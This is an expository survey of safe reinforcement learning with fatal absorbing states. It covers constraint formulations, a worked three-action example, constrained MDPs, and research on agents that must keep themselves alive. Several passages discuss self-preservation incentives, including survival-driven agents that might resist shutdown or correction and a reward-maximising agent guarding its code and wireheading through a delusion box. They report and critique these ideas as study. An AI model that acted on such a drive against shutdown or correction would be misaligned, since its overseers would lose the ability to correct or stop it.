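# Constraints that forbid an agent from ever entering a fatal state, and what happens when that state is its own end

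## What it means to forbid a fatal state

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot, a plant controller or a piece of software, to maximize a numerical reward through trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning also forbids the agent from entering certain states. Some of these states are temporary, as when a car drifts over a lane marking and comes back. A *fatal state* is a failure state that the agent cannot leave, and often it is the agent's own end, such as a wrecked robot or an erased program. Researchers have expressed the prohibition on entering such states mathematically in several ways, which differ considerably in how much risk of death they allow and in what happens to an agent that cannot bring the risk to zero.

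### States, actions and endings

The common framework is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, present as an idealised form of the learning problem. At each discrete time step, the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state (the transition probability) depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future, such as a robot's battery charge and perhaps the wear on its joints. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

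One compares policies by adding up their rewards. The sum may be infinite if the future is unlimited, so each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. The Bellman equation expresses this value recursively, as the reward expected now plus γ times the value expected at the next step.

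An *absorbing* state is one from which every action leads back to the same state. A *terminal* state is one at which an episode, a single run of the task, ends. Sutton and Barto unify the two in their notation by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state that gives only zero reward. This is harmless for computing returns, but it hides a distinction that matters for safety, because escaping a maze and falling off a cliff are both followed by zero reward forever. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, keep the distinction by separating error states, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter, from non-error terminal states. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines an error state as one where control ends with damage to the agent, the learning system or anything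 outside them, and a non-error terminal state as one where control ends normally. Under that definition, the agent's own destruction and an injury to a bystander are both error states, with no mathematical distinction between them.

Many textbook failures are not fatal. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans and may run its battery flat. Someone then rescues it, at a reward of −3, and it starts again fully charged. In their pole-balancing task, the pole is reset to vertical after each fall. Even where a failure ends the episode, the learner normally gets another one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that conventional algorithms assume the agent can eventually reach any state from any other under a suitable policy. A fatal state breaks this assumption, and an agent that enters one outside a simulator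 has no second episode in which to use what it learned.

### The forbidden event and the states already lost

Write F for the set of fatal states and s(t) for the state at step t. The event to forbid is

∃ t : s(t) ∈ F

or in words, that at some time or other the agent is in the failure set. Geibel and Wysotzki define the risk of a policy, from a given starting state, as the probability of this event. It covers the whole future. The *hazard* is a more local quantity, the probability of entering the fatal state in one time step, given survival so far, and small hazards compound. An agent with a constant hazard of 1 in 100 has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 steps and roughly 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000. Over an unlimited future its death is certain, and the same holds for any hazard that never drops below some fixed positive number, however small. Survival forever keeps a positive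 probability only if the hazard reaches zero or shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 1 in 100 and halves at every step, for instance, the probability of ever dying stays below 2 percent.

Checking at each step that the next action does not lead into F is not enough, because from some states outside F the agent can no longer avoid it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop, even if it brakes at once. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but is not yet on the ground, and a car on a slope too steep for its engine. A rule that checks only the next step allows the agent into all of these states, and it fails when no permitted action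 remains. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the driver had to slow down earlier, while the car could still stop in time.

The prohibition must therefore also cover every state from which F is inevitable. An engineer can usually list the failures, but which states are doomed depends on the dynamics, and the agent or its designers must work that out. Thomas and colleagues make the task manageable by assuming that failure follows any doomed state within a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent does. The car, for example, needs to look no further ahead than the time it takes to come to a full stop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) relies on a similar assumption. The assumption suits collisions and falls well enough, but it leaves out slow decline, which is a natural way for an agent to end, as when a machine wears out and no spare parts are available.

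Terminology in this area varies. A doomed state is "irrecoverable" for Thomas and colleagues and in *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a "dead end" in the work on dead-end avoidance, and "unviable" for Eisele and colleagues. More confusingly, "safe" has more than one meaning. Thomas and colleagues reserve it for states that are neither failed nor doomed, while Eisele and colleagues, who note that the literature uses the term inconsistently, count the stumbling robot as safe because it has not hit the ground. A report that an agent "stayed in safe states" can therefore mean that it avoided both failed and doomed states, or only that it had not failed yet.

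When outcomes depend on chance, *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) calls a state viable if some policy avoids failure from there at all times with probability one. Eisele and colleagues consider systems with unbounded random disturbances, where they hold that no such guarantee over an infinite future is possible, and require only a high probability of avoiding failure over a finite number of steps. If every action carries at least some fixed probability of failure, however small, then failure is eventually certain from every state, no state is viable by the first definition, and policies differ only in how long the agent survives.

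### Formulations and tests

Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraint formulations, in all of which the agent maximises expected reward over the policies that satisfy the constraint. There are six main approaches when the forbidden state is fatal, some of them outside that list. An expected-cost constraint limits how much failure a policy may incur on average over many runs. A chance constraint caps the probability of failure during a stated period. An almost-sure constraint requires this probability to be exactly zero. A Lyapunov method assigns a number to each state and allows only actions that keep the number within a bound or reduce it, which certifies step by step that the constraint holds. A viability method confines the agent to the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can avoid failure for all time. A finite penalty replaces the constraint with a deduction from the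 reward when failure occurs, which is meant to have the same effect if it is large enough.

Any of these can go wrong when failure is permanent. A constraint is *trivially satisfied* if a policy meets it without achieving its purpose. For example, a rule that covers only the next ten steps permits a car to continue even if it is certain to crash on the eleventh. A constraint is *infeasible* if no policy satisfies it, in which case the agent's behaviour depends on how the algorithm handles violations. A survival term is *dominant* if it is weighted so heavily that the task reward no longer affects the choice of policy. The agent may then survive very reliably without doing the task it was built for.

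Geibel and Wysotzki ran a small experiment that shows two of these troubles. Their agent moves on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of which are error states along two edges. Two goal cells give a reward of 1 and end the episode. One is close to the dangerous edges and the other is far from them. Each move has a 0.21 probability of going in one of the three directions the agent did not choose. They required the risk of entering an error state to be at most 0.13 from every other cell, which was feasible. A limit of zero would have been infeasible, because any move from a cell next to an error state can end in one.

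When the algorithm gives the reward no weight, the agent minimises risk alone. From one cell near the dangerous corner, it walks to the more distant goal, although the nearer one would give the reward sooner. Averaged over starting cells, this policy had a value of 0.442, while a policy that ignored risk had a value of 0.46 but broke the limit at two cells. The algorithm raised the weight on reward step by step and stopped at a weight of 0.64, with a policy between the two that still respected the limit.

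The agent that minimized only risk still headed for the goals, because an episode that ends at a goal can no longer end in an error.

### The three-action example

A much smaller process, with one living state and one dead state, makes it possible to compare the formulations by hand. The dead state is absorbing and gives a reward of 0. In the living state, the agent can work, guard or hide. Working gives a reward of 1 with a hazard of 0.01, guarding gives 0.2 with a hazard of e, and hiding gives 0 with a hazard of e/2. The agent receives the reward for its action even on the step that kills it, and the discount factor is 0.99.

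The process comes in two versions. In the *avoidable-hazard* version, e = 0, so an agent that guards or hides lives forever. In the *residual-hazard* version, e = 0.0001, so every action carries some danger.

| Action | Reward per step | Hazard (avoidable) | Hazard (residual) | Value of always choosing it (avoidable) | Value of always choosing it (residual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 50.25 |
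| Guard | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0001 | 20 | 19.80 |
| Hide | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding is useful as a test of whether survival dominates reward, because an agent with any interest in reward has almost no reason to hide. In the residual version, hiding carries half the hazard of guarding but earns no reward, so an agent that hides there has stopped giving the task any weight. In the avoidable version, hiding and guarding are equally safe, so an agent that cares even slightly about reward will guard.

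Some formulations also need a cost of death. It occurs once, on arrival in the dead state, one step after the fatal action, so it is discounted by one more factor of 0.99 than the reward for that action. Counting it only once is a convention. Thomas and colleagues instead apply a penalty at every step the agent spends in an absorbing failure state. At this discount factor, a penalty of 1 at every step is equivalent to a single penalty of 100 on arrival.

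Without a constraint or a death cost, the values follow from the Bellman equation. An agent that always works receives 1 now and survives to the next step with probability 0.99. If it survives, its value there is again V, discounted by 0.99, so V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives V = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.25. An agent that always guards has a value of 0.2/0.01 = 20 in the avoidable version and 0.2/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 19.80 in the residual one. Because there is only one living state and it looks the same at every step, mixing or alternating actions can't beat always taking the best one.

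An agent that dies loses the rewards it would have gone on to collect, even though the dead state has a reward of 0 and there is no explicit penalty. Geibel and Wysotzki call this loss an implicit punishment. In the avoidable version, working for one step instead of guarding gives 0.8 more reward immediately, but carries a 0.01 chance of losing a future worth about 50. After one step's discount, the expected loss is about 0.50, which is less than the gain and so too small to deter the agent from working.

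Its size depends on the rewards for staying alive. Suppose the designer adds 0.7 to the reward of every action and leaves the dead state at 0. In the avoidable version, always working is then worth about 85.4 and always guarding is worth 90, so the agent guards. Benchmark tasks in the field often include such a bonus, but Thomas and colleagues removed it from theirs so that the task reward would not include the safety objective. The three-action example omits it for the same reason. Its unconstrained agent works at every step in both versions, lasts 100 steps on average and dies with probability one, although in the avoidable version it could have survived forever by guarding.

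## Why an agent's own end might be the forbidden state

An engineer may forbid a robot from wrecking itself because robots are expensive. Some researchers in artificial life and reinforcement learning forbid an agent's own end because they want agents that must work to survive, as animals do. They expect such agents to cope better with unfamiliar conditions and perhaps to care about others.

### Agents built to stay alive

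The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby described an animal by its *essential variables*, such as water and energy levels, which must stay within certain limits for it to live. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) turned this description into a reinforcement learning problem for an agent whose only aim is to maximise the probability that it is alive at every step up to some horizon.

For a given sequence of states, that probability is the product of the survival probabilities at each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises, so Yoshida sets the reward to

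r(t) = log P(alive at t + 1 | s(t))

This log reward is zero when survival is certain and negative otherwise. The expected sum of these rewards is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability, and the policy that maximises one may not maximise the other. Suppose one policy always gives a survival probability of 0.5, and a second gives 0.99 or 0.05 with equal chance. The second has the higher overall chance of survival, 0.52, but the first has the higher average log reward, −0.69 against −1.50.

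Yoshida tested the reward on a grid of nine cells containing food and poison. The agent's battery ranges from 0 to 100, loses 1 at each step and gains 5 from food. Survival is certain when the battery is at 60 and becomes less likely the further it is from 60. Eating poison halves the chance of surviving that step. The agent has to learn which objects are food and which are poison, and it never receives a positive reward, even for eating. It learned to keep its battery near 60, and the median number of poison objects it ate was zero. An agent that acted at random did not survive beyond 25 steps. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, reports similar learning in environments with visual input.

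The agent in the grid experiment started a new episode after each death, and it died thousands of times while learning to survive. Yoshida acknowledges that a robot with a single lifetime would need some prior knowledge of its environment.

In the residual-hazard version of the three-action example, an agent with this reward alone would hide at every step. Its probability of surviving 1,000 steps would be 0.951, compared with 0.905 if it guarded instead. Survival dominates by design, which is reasonable for a model of an animal but not for a machine with a job to do.

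Another family of designs rewards the agent for recovering. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), the agent has a *drive* D that measures how far its internal state is from a set point, and its reward is β(D(t) − D(t + 1)), where β is a scaling constant. The agent gains reward as it returns to the set point and loses reward as it drifts away. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) uses the same kind of reward and gives the agent a "vulnerable" body, which makes it harder for the agent to look after itself as its condition worsens.

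### Self-preservation without a reward

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) describes a Self-Preserving Agent that works without reward. The agent has a simulated physiology with absorbing death states, which it will enter unless it plans and acts to meet its body's needs. It chooses goals by how much they increase its *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of how much influence its actions have over future states.

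In a death state every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero, its lowest possible value. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has a reason to avoid death even without a penalty for dying. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes this effect in a simulated world with a stream of lava. An agent that sought only to increase its empowerment at the next step picked up a block and placed it over the lava as a bridge, because each move gave it more options. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that adding an energy level to the state would lead such an agent to forage, explore and return to base. It also notes that the agent can get stuck playing with any controllable object that has many states.

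Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, combine survival with a task. In their example, a honey badger must bring honey and flowers to a friend, and it must drink along the way to avoid dying of thirst. For each state x, their method computes κ(x), the highest achievable probability of completing a goal without first violating a constraint:

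κ(x) = max over actions a of [ f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) × Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

Here f₁ is the probability that the goal is complete and no constraint is broken, f₂ is the probability that the goal is incomplete and no constraint is broken, so the badger can carry on, and the sum runs over possible next states x′. The equation has no separate penalty for death, which only ends the chance of success. But κ depends on survival only until the goal is complete, so a badger that delivers the honey and then dies of thirst scores as well as one that lives. Ringstrom and Schrater also use empowerment to choose between goals, which would count against a delivery that leaves the badger dying.

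### Mortality, generalisation and care

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for mortal agents in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They start from two facts about living things. The first is that a body is part of the world and can be damaged by it, including the parts that sense, act and decide. The second is that an organism drifts towards a terminal state unless it works to prevent this, and nobody will reset it once it gets there.

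Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent whose own end is the forbidden state has to generalise. To keep its options open for a long time, it needs a model of cause and effect that still holds when conditions change, and habits fitted to one task won't be enough. It also cannot learn from a mistake that ends it, so it should become cautious about irreversible actions in general. The researchers regard this caution as a safeguard, because irreversible gambles are among the most dangerous things a powerful AI system could attempt.

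The argument for care is that other agents can increase or reduce what an agent can do later, so helping them stay in working order can serve the agent's own long-term survival. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent with imperfect control over its own body has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings, and may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

Their evidence comes from simulations by other researchers. Agents that used internal body states to choose between policies outperformed standard designs, and the advantage grew in more complex environments. Agents that sought the greatest variety of future actions and states went straight to food when their energy was low and moved about freely otherwise. When the state also included a pet, such an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so the pet could move more.

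A further experiment weakens the case for care. Two agents each had to maintain themselves to survive and could observe the other's condition, but an agent helped its partner only when the partner's condition was part of its own drive. Shared vulnerability and good information were evidently not enough, and the designers had to build in concern for others.

### Limits imposed by a modeller and limits of the system itself

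In all these designs, someone has to decide what counts as dead. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) distinguishes two sources for the boundary between life and death. A modeller imposes an *extrinsic* limit, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen concentration. An *intrinsic* limit arises from the system's own organisation. The components keep one another going, and the individual ends when they no longer can.

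The limit on Yoshida's battery is extrinsic. An agent with a full battery has only a 0.20 chance of surviving the step because of the formula Yoshida chose, not because of anything a full battery does to a machine.

Beer and colleagues worked out an example of an intrinsic limit for a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid by continually rebuilding itself. They mapped the 352 local processes involved and the 5,912 dependencies between them, and derived which surroundings a glider can survive. They also classified every arrangement of the 78 cells that make up a glider and the two layers around it. Of the arrangements with a glider at the centre, only about 1 in 800 still contain a glider one step later.

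The glider's fate depends partly on cells in the outer layer, which it cannot sense. An agent may likewise be unable to observe everything that decides whether it lives. The intrinsic boundary also depends partly on how survival is defined. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the organisation as the end of the glider, but they note that the boundary would move if a glider that immediately reassembled itself counted as having survived.

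Biologists face the same difficulty with real cells. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, point out that experiments measure indicators of death rather than death itself. Researchers once thought a cell was certain to die when the outer membranes of its mitochondria became porous, but later work found that cells can recover if enough mitochondria survive.

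In safe reinforcement learning, the designer nearly always decides which states belong to the fatal set F, rather than deriving them from what would end the agent. If the designer chooses the wrong states, an agent can satisfy the constraint and still be destroyed, or turn down useful work to avoid a state it would have survived.

### Death as missing probability

When failure is the agent's own death, the agent also stops observing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) includes this in a mathematical model of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

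At each step the agent acts and then receives a *percept*, consisting of an observation and a reward. For technical reasons, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

where h is the history so far, a is the action, ν is the model of the environment and the sum runs over all possible percepts e. If they have a total probability of 0.99, the missing 0.01 is the hazard. An agent that receives no percept has nothing on which to base another action, so its life is over.

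Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, this is equivalent to the absorbing dead state of the three-action example. Assigning the missing probability to an extra percept that, once received, repeats forever with a reward of zero leaves the value of every policy unchanged. An agent can therefore treat death as worth exactly zero without explicitly representing it.

Whether a value of zero makes death good or bad for an agent depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment will not take an action that leads to certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available.

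Suppose the three-action example has a fourth action, quitting, which gives no reward and kills the agent at once. Quitting is worth 0 and always working is worth 50.25, so the agent works. If we subtract 2 from the reward of every action but leave the dead state at 0, always working is worth −50.25 and quitting is worth −2, so the agent quits. Subtracting 2 from the dead state's reward as well would lower every value by 200 and restore the original choice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the agent's choice. It can when death is modeled as missing probability, because the value of death stays fixed at zero while the other values change.

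The result on self-preservation covers only certain and immediate death. The original worker also has non-negative rewards, and it accepts a 0.01 chance of dying at every step until it does.

The sign of the rewards matters for the survival agents too. Yoshida's agent never receives a positive reward, but it doesn't seek death, because a state in which death is certain has a reward of log 0, or minus infinity. But with a reward for returning to a set point, an agent in irreversible decline can expect only negative rewards, so it scores higher by dying at once than by surviving longer, unless the designer adds a penalty for death.

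### What a survivor learns about its own risk

A real agent has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but it has never experienced its own death. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with an imaginary safe one, which never kills the agent and gives it the same percept probabilities that a survivor would have in the true one. Each time the agent survives a step, its odds for the risky environment over the safe one are multiplied by the probability of surviving that step in the risky environment. If the chance of death is 0.01 per step, surviving 1,000 steps reduces those odds by a factor of about 23,000. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from it after dying.

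AIXI's estimate of its probability of death provably tends to zero along the path it follows, whatever the true risk. The proof requires a computable true environment and relies on AIXI's particular prior. However, other Bayesian agents share part of the result if their hypotheses include the environment's safe twin, which is identical except that the agent cannot die. For them, too, the odds against the safe twin never rise while they survive. The limit applies only to an agent that survives forever, which has probability zero if the hazard is constant, but the estimate can become badly wrong in a finite time.

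Suppose an agent starts with equal belief in two hypotheses, that working has a hazard of 0.01 and that it has none, so its initial estimate of the hazard is 0.005. Its designers let it work for a trial period and then impose a limit of 0.001 on the estimated hazard. If the agent has survived 219 steps, its estimate is just below 0.001 and the constraint permits it to keep working, even if the true hazard is 0.01. In that case, about 11 percent of such agents survive the trial, and all of them underestimate the hazard.

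The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly. If half of all such agents had a safe job, about 1 in 10 of the survivors would be in danger, as the estimate implies. But that average doesn't help a designer keep a particular agent out of a particular danger. Any constraint that uses the agent's own estimate of its death probability becomes more permissive the longer the agent takes the risk and survives.

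Near misses do not correct the error in this setting, because the safe twin predicts them at least as well. The designer has to rule out the safe twin by supplying what the agent cannot learn, for instance by testing similar machines until they break and requiring the agent to assume it is equally fragile.

The estimate declines only for risks that the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that could jump off a cliff but always takes a safe action instead. Because it has never jumped and survived, it can keep believing that jumping is fatal.

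### Rewards that already favour survival

Ring and Orseau (*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, 2011) reach a more extreme conclusion about agents that can tamper with their own inputs. Their agent's code is part of the environment, and the environment can rewrite it. The agent also has a "delusion box" that lets it replace its observations, including its reward signal, with anything it chooses.

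A reward-maximising agent sets the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. After that, the main threat to its reward is a change to its code that stops it from operating the box. Ring and Orseau compare it with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They assume the code can change only into one simple program, which always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility and behave identically.

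Ring and Orseau argue this for a special case rather than as a general theorem, and the argument strictly applies only to an agent that already knows its environment. They expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. "Survival" here means preserving a particular piece of code, which is only one possible rule for what counts as the same agent.

Ring and Orseau found one exception among the four kinds of agent they studied. A knowledge-seeking agent, which is rewarded for learning about its environment, must also keep its code intact, but that alone gives it no new knowledge, so it has to keep dealing with the outside world. The reward-maximising agent cares about that world only as a source of threats. Ring and Orseau call its behaviour undesirable.

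A constraint against the agent's death may thus duplicate an incentive that the rewards already provide. In the avoidable-hazard version of the three-action example, a rule against dying changes nothing for the agent with the 0.7 bonus, which guards anyway. With the original rewards, the rule makes the agent guard instead of work. With negative rewards, it forces the agent to stay alive even though doing so lowers its total reward. A designer therefore needs to check what the agent would do without a survival constraint before adding one.

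### The case against a survival drive

Many designers would prefer an agent with no drive to preserve itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. The simulations they cite give little support to either claim, because the agents foraged, moved about and sometimes helped a partner, but did not face an operator who wanted to switch them off.

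Martin and colleagues suggest using the opposite drive. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became capable enough, which might stop it from improving itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, since its designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

A designer can also leave the agent's own end out of the fatal set, keep injuries to bystanders in it, and treat the loss of the machine as an ordinary expense. This removes the constraint, but the agent still has a reason to avoid its end if it gets more reward alive than dead. To make the worker in the three-action example indifferent to death, the designer would have to give the dead state a reward of 1 at every step, the same reward the agent gets for working.

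## Expected-cost constraints: a budget for failure

A popular way to limit failure is to give the agent a budget for it. The agent collects a cost alongside its reward, and a policy is acceptable if its average cost over many runs stays within the budget. When the cost counts deaths, the budget is the average number of deaths per run that the designer will tolerate to get the work done.

### The constrained Markov decision process

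A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost function c and a budget d. The agent's problem is to

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(t) ] ≤ d

where the sums run over all time steps t, and E is the average over the starting state, the environment's transitions and any random choices the policy makes. The standard treatment is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, reissued in 2021). Some researchers use a separate discount factor for the cost, and some do not discount it at all. A designer can also impose several costs at once, each with its own budget, for instance one for deaths and one for energy.

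### What one death costs

The definition leaves open whether the agent pays once for entering the fatal state or at every step it spends there.

The simplest rule assigns a cost of 1 to entering the fatal state and applies no discount. The total cost of a run is then 1 if the agent dies and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected cost is the probability of ever dying. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this. They add an extra state that follows the error states and assign the cost to the move into it, which also counts a run correctly if it starts in an error state. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022), which presents a planner for a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle, assigns the cost to the transition into failure itself. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) also covers hazards that the agent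 can leave and enter again. It adds a marker to the state that changes at the first visit, so later visits add no cost.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a patient's death in intensive care, an investor's bankruptcy and a power blackout as examples of failures to limit in this way. Its loose definition seems to allow a cost of 1 for acting inside a failure state as well as for entering one. Under that reading, an agent in an absorbing failure state incurs the cost again at every step while the run continues.

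The three-action example also charges 1 on arrival, but with a discount, as Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) do in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. Let C be the discounted death cost of always choosing an action with hazard h. At the next step the agent is either dead, at a cost of 1, or alive and facing C again, so C = γ(h + (1 − h)C), which gives

C = γh / (1 − γ(1 − h))

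For working, this is 0.0099/0.0199 ≈ 0.4975. It is smaller than the probability of ever dying because it averages the chances of dying within different horizons, giving more weight to nearer ones. The table compares the charging rules in the residual-hazard version, where every policy eventually ends in death.

| Action | Charged once, no discount | Charged once, discounted | Charged every step, discounted |
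|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.4975 | 49.75 |
| Guard | 1 | 0.0098 | 0.98 |
| Hide | 1 | 0.0049 | 0.49 |

If an agent incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends dead, the total depends on how early it dies. In a run of 1,000 steps without discounting, dying with 900 steps left costs 900, and dying with 100 left costs 100. A budget of 10 for the average cost per run therefore allows one death with 900 steps left in every 90 runs, or one with 100 left in every 10. Wachi and colleagues use a per-step cost for unsafe states, and note that the expected number of unsafe steps is never less than the probability of at least one. Limiting the expected number is therefore a cautious way to put the same limit on the probability. With a fatal state, it can be extremely cautious. If the run has no end and the cost is not discounted, any chance of death makes the expected cost infinite, so no finite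 budget allows it.

Averaging the per-step charge over an endless run avoids this. The average tends to 1 if the agent ever dies and is 0 otherwise, so its expectation is again the probability of ever dying. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses a long-run average of this kind for an agent that must reach a target and avoid an absorbing failure set.

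If the episode ends at failure, the total may leave out the cost of failing. Chow and colleagues add up costs only until the step before the terminal state. Their total still includes the hazardous regions, because the agent enters those earlier in the run. But if a designer borrows this convention and makes death the terminal state, dying adds no cost, so every policy stays within any budget.

If the agent incurs costs while alive, the constraint can even favor early death. Suppose each step of life in the three-action example costs 0.1 in energy and death costs nothing. Always working has an expected discounted cost of 5.03, and always guarding has one of 9.90 because the agent lives much longer. A budget of 6 therefore permits always working but forbids always guarding, although guarding is 100 times safer.

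### Finding the best policy within the budget

For a finite process with known probabilities, the best policy can be computed exactly. The method describes a policy by its *occupancy measure* x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected reward is Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and the expected cost is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a), both of which are linear in x. Visits to each state must also balance. They equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

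Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum on the right runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy, and dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability with which that policy chooses a. The whole problem is now a linear programme, which standard software can solve. *Linear programming formulation* writes it out for the discounted case.

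For the living state in the residual version, the programme is to maximise x(work) + 0.2 x(guard) subject to

0.0199 x(work) + 0.010099 x(guard) + 0.01005 x(hide) = 1

0.0099 x(work) + 0.000099 x(guard) + 0.0000495 x(hide) ≤ d

The equation balances the visits, and the inequality limits the risk of death. A linear programme with two such constraints has an optimal solution with at most two non-zero variables, so the agent never needs more than two of its three actions.

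If the budget d is below 0.0049, no policy can satisfy the constraint, because even an agent that always hides exceeds the budget. At d = 0.0049, the only permitted policy is to hide at every step. As d grows towards 0.0098, the agent mixes hiding with guarding. At d = 0.006 it hides in 78 percent of its steps and its value is only 4.36, so survival is nearly dominant. Between 0.0098 and 0.4975, the agent mixes guarding with working. From 0.4975 upwards, every policy is permitted and the agent always works.

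A budget of 0.5 is therefore trivially satisfied and permits the agent to work until it dies, though someone might read it as an even chance of survival. Removing the discount does not help in this version, because every policy then has an expected cost of exactly 1, so any budget below 1 is infeasible and a budget of 1 permits everything. In the avoidable-hazard version, a budget of zero makes the agent guard forever, as the designer wants.

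When the budget is tight enough to matter, the agent usually uses all of it, because the constraint doesn't reward being safer than required. At d = 0.1 in the residual version, the best policy that ignores the past works with probability 0.103 at each step and otherwise guards. Its value is 25.4, compared with 19.8 for always guarding.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that makes no random choices. With a budget, the best policy may need to randomise, because the safer action may leave part of the budget unused while the action with the higher reward exceeds it. Only a little randomness is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision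 processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves a similar limit for long-run averages in processes where every non-random policy settles into a single recurring set of states.

Forbidding randomness can make a CMDP harder to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) acknowledges that random choices are hard to defend in products such as self-driving cars, where someone has to explain what happened. But it shows that even checking whether a non-random policy can satisfy the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large problems. The proof takes the well-known problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, and turns it into a CMDP.

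The same post shows that a policy that ignores the past can do as well as any other if reward and cost share a discount factor. This can fail if the death cost has no discount. In the avoidable version, an agent that works with any fixed positive probability at each step is sure to die eventually, so under a budget of 0.1 a policy that ignores the past can only guard or hide. An agent that counts its steps can work ten times and then guard forever, with a 0.096 risk of ever dying and a value of 25.5 instead of 20.

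### The case for a budget

The main argument for the expected-cost constraint is that it is tractable. Wachi and colleagues attribute much of its popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the reward. When both use the same discount factor, a weighted sum of the two is the value of a single combined reward, which ordinary learning algorithms can maximise for any given weight, or multiplier. Several well-known algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation and reward-constrained policy optimisation, start from this formulation.

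Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give upper and lower bounds on how much data these problems require in the discounted case. Wei, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, extend the study to long-run averages. Vaswani and colleagues separately analyze the setting where the learned policy may slightly exceed the budget. With a fatal state, that tolerance allows an additional risk of death, which can be large compared with the budget. In the residual version, exceeding the budget by 0.005 is enough to permit guarding when the budget itself permits only hiding.

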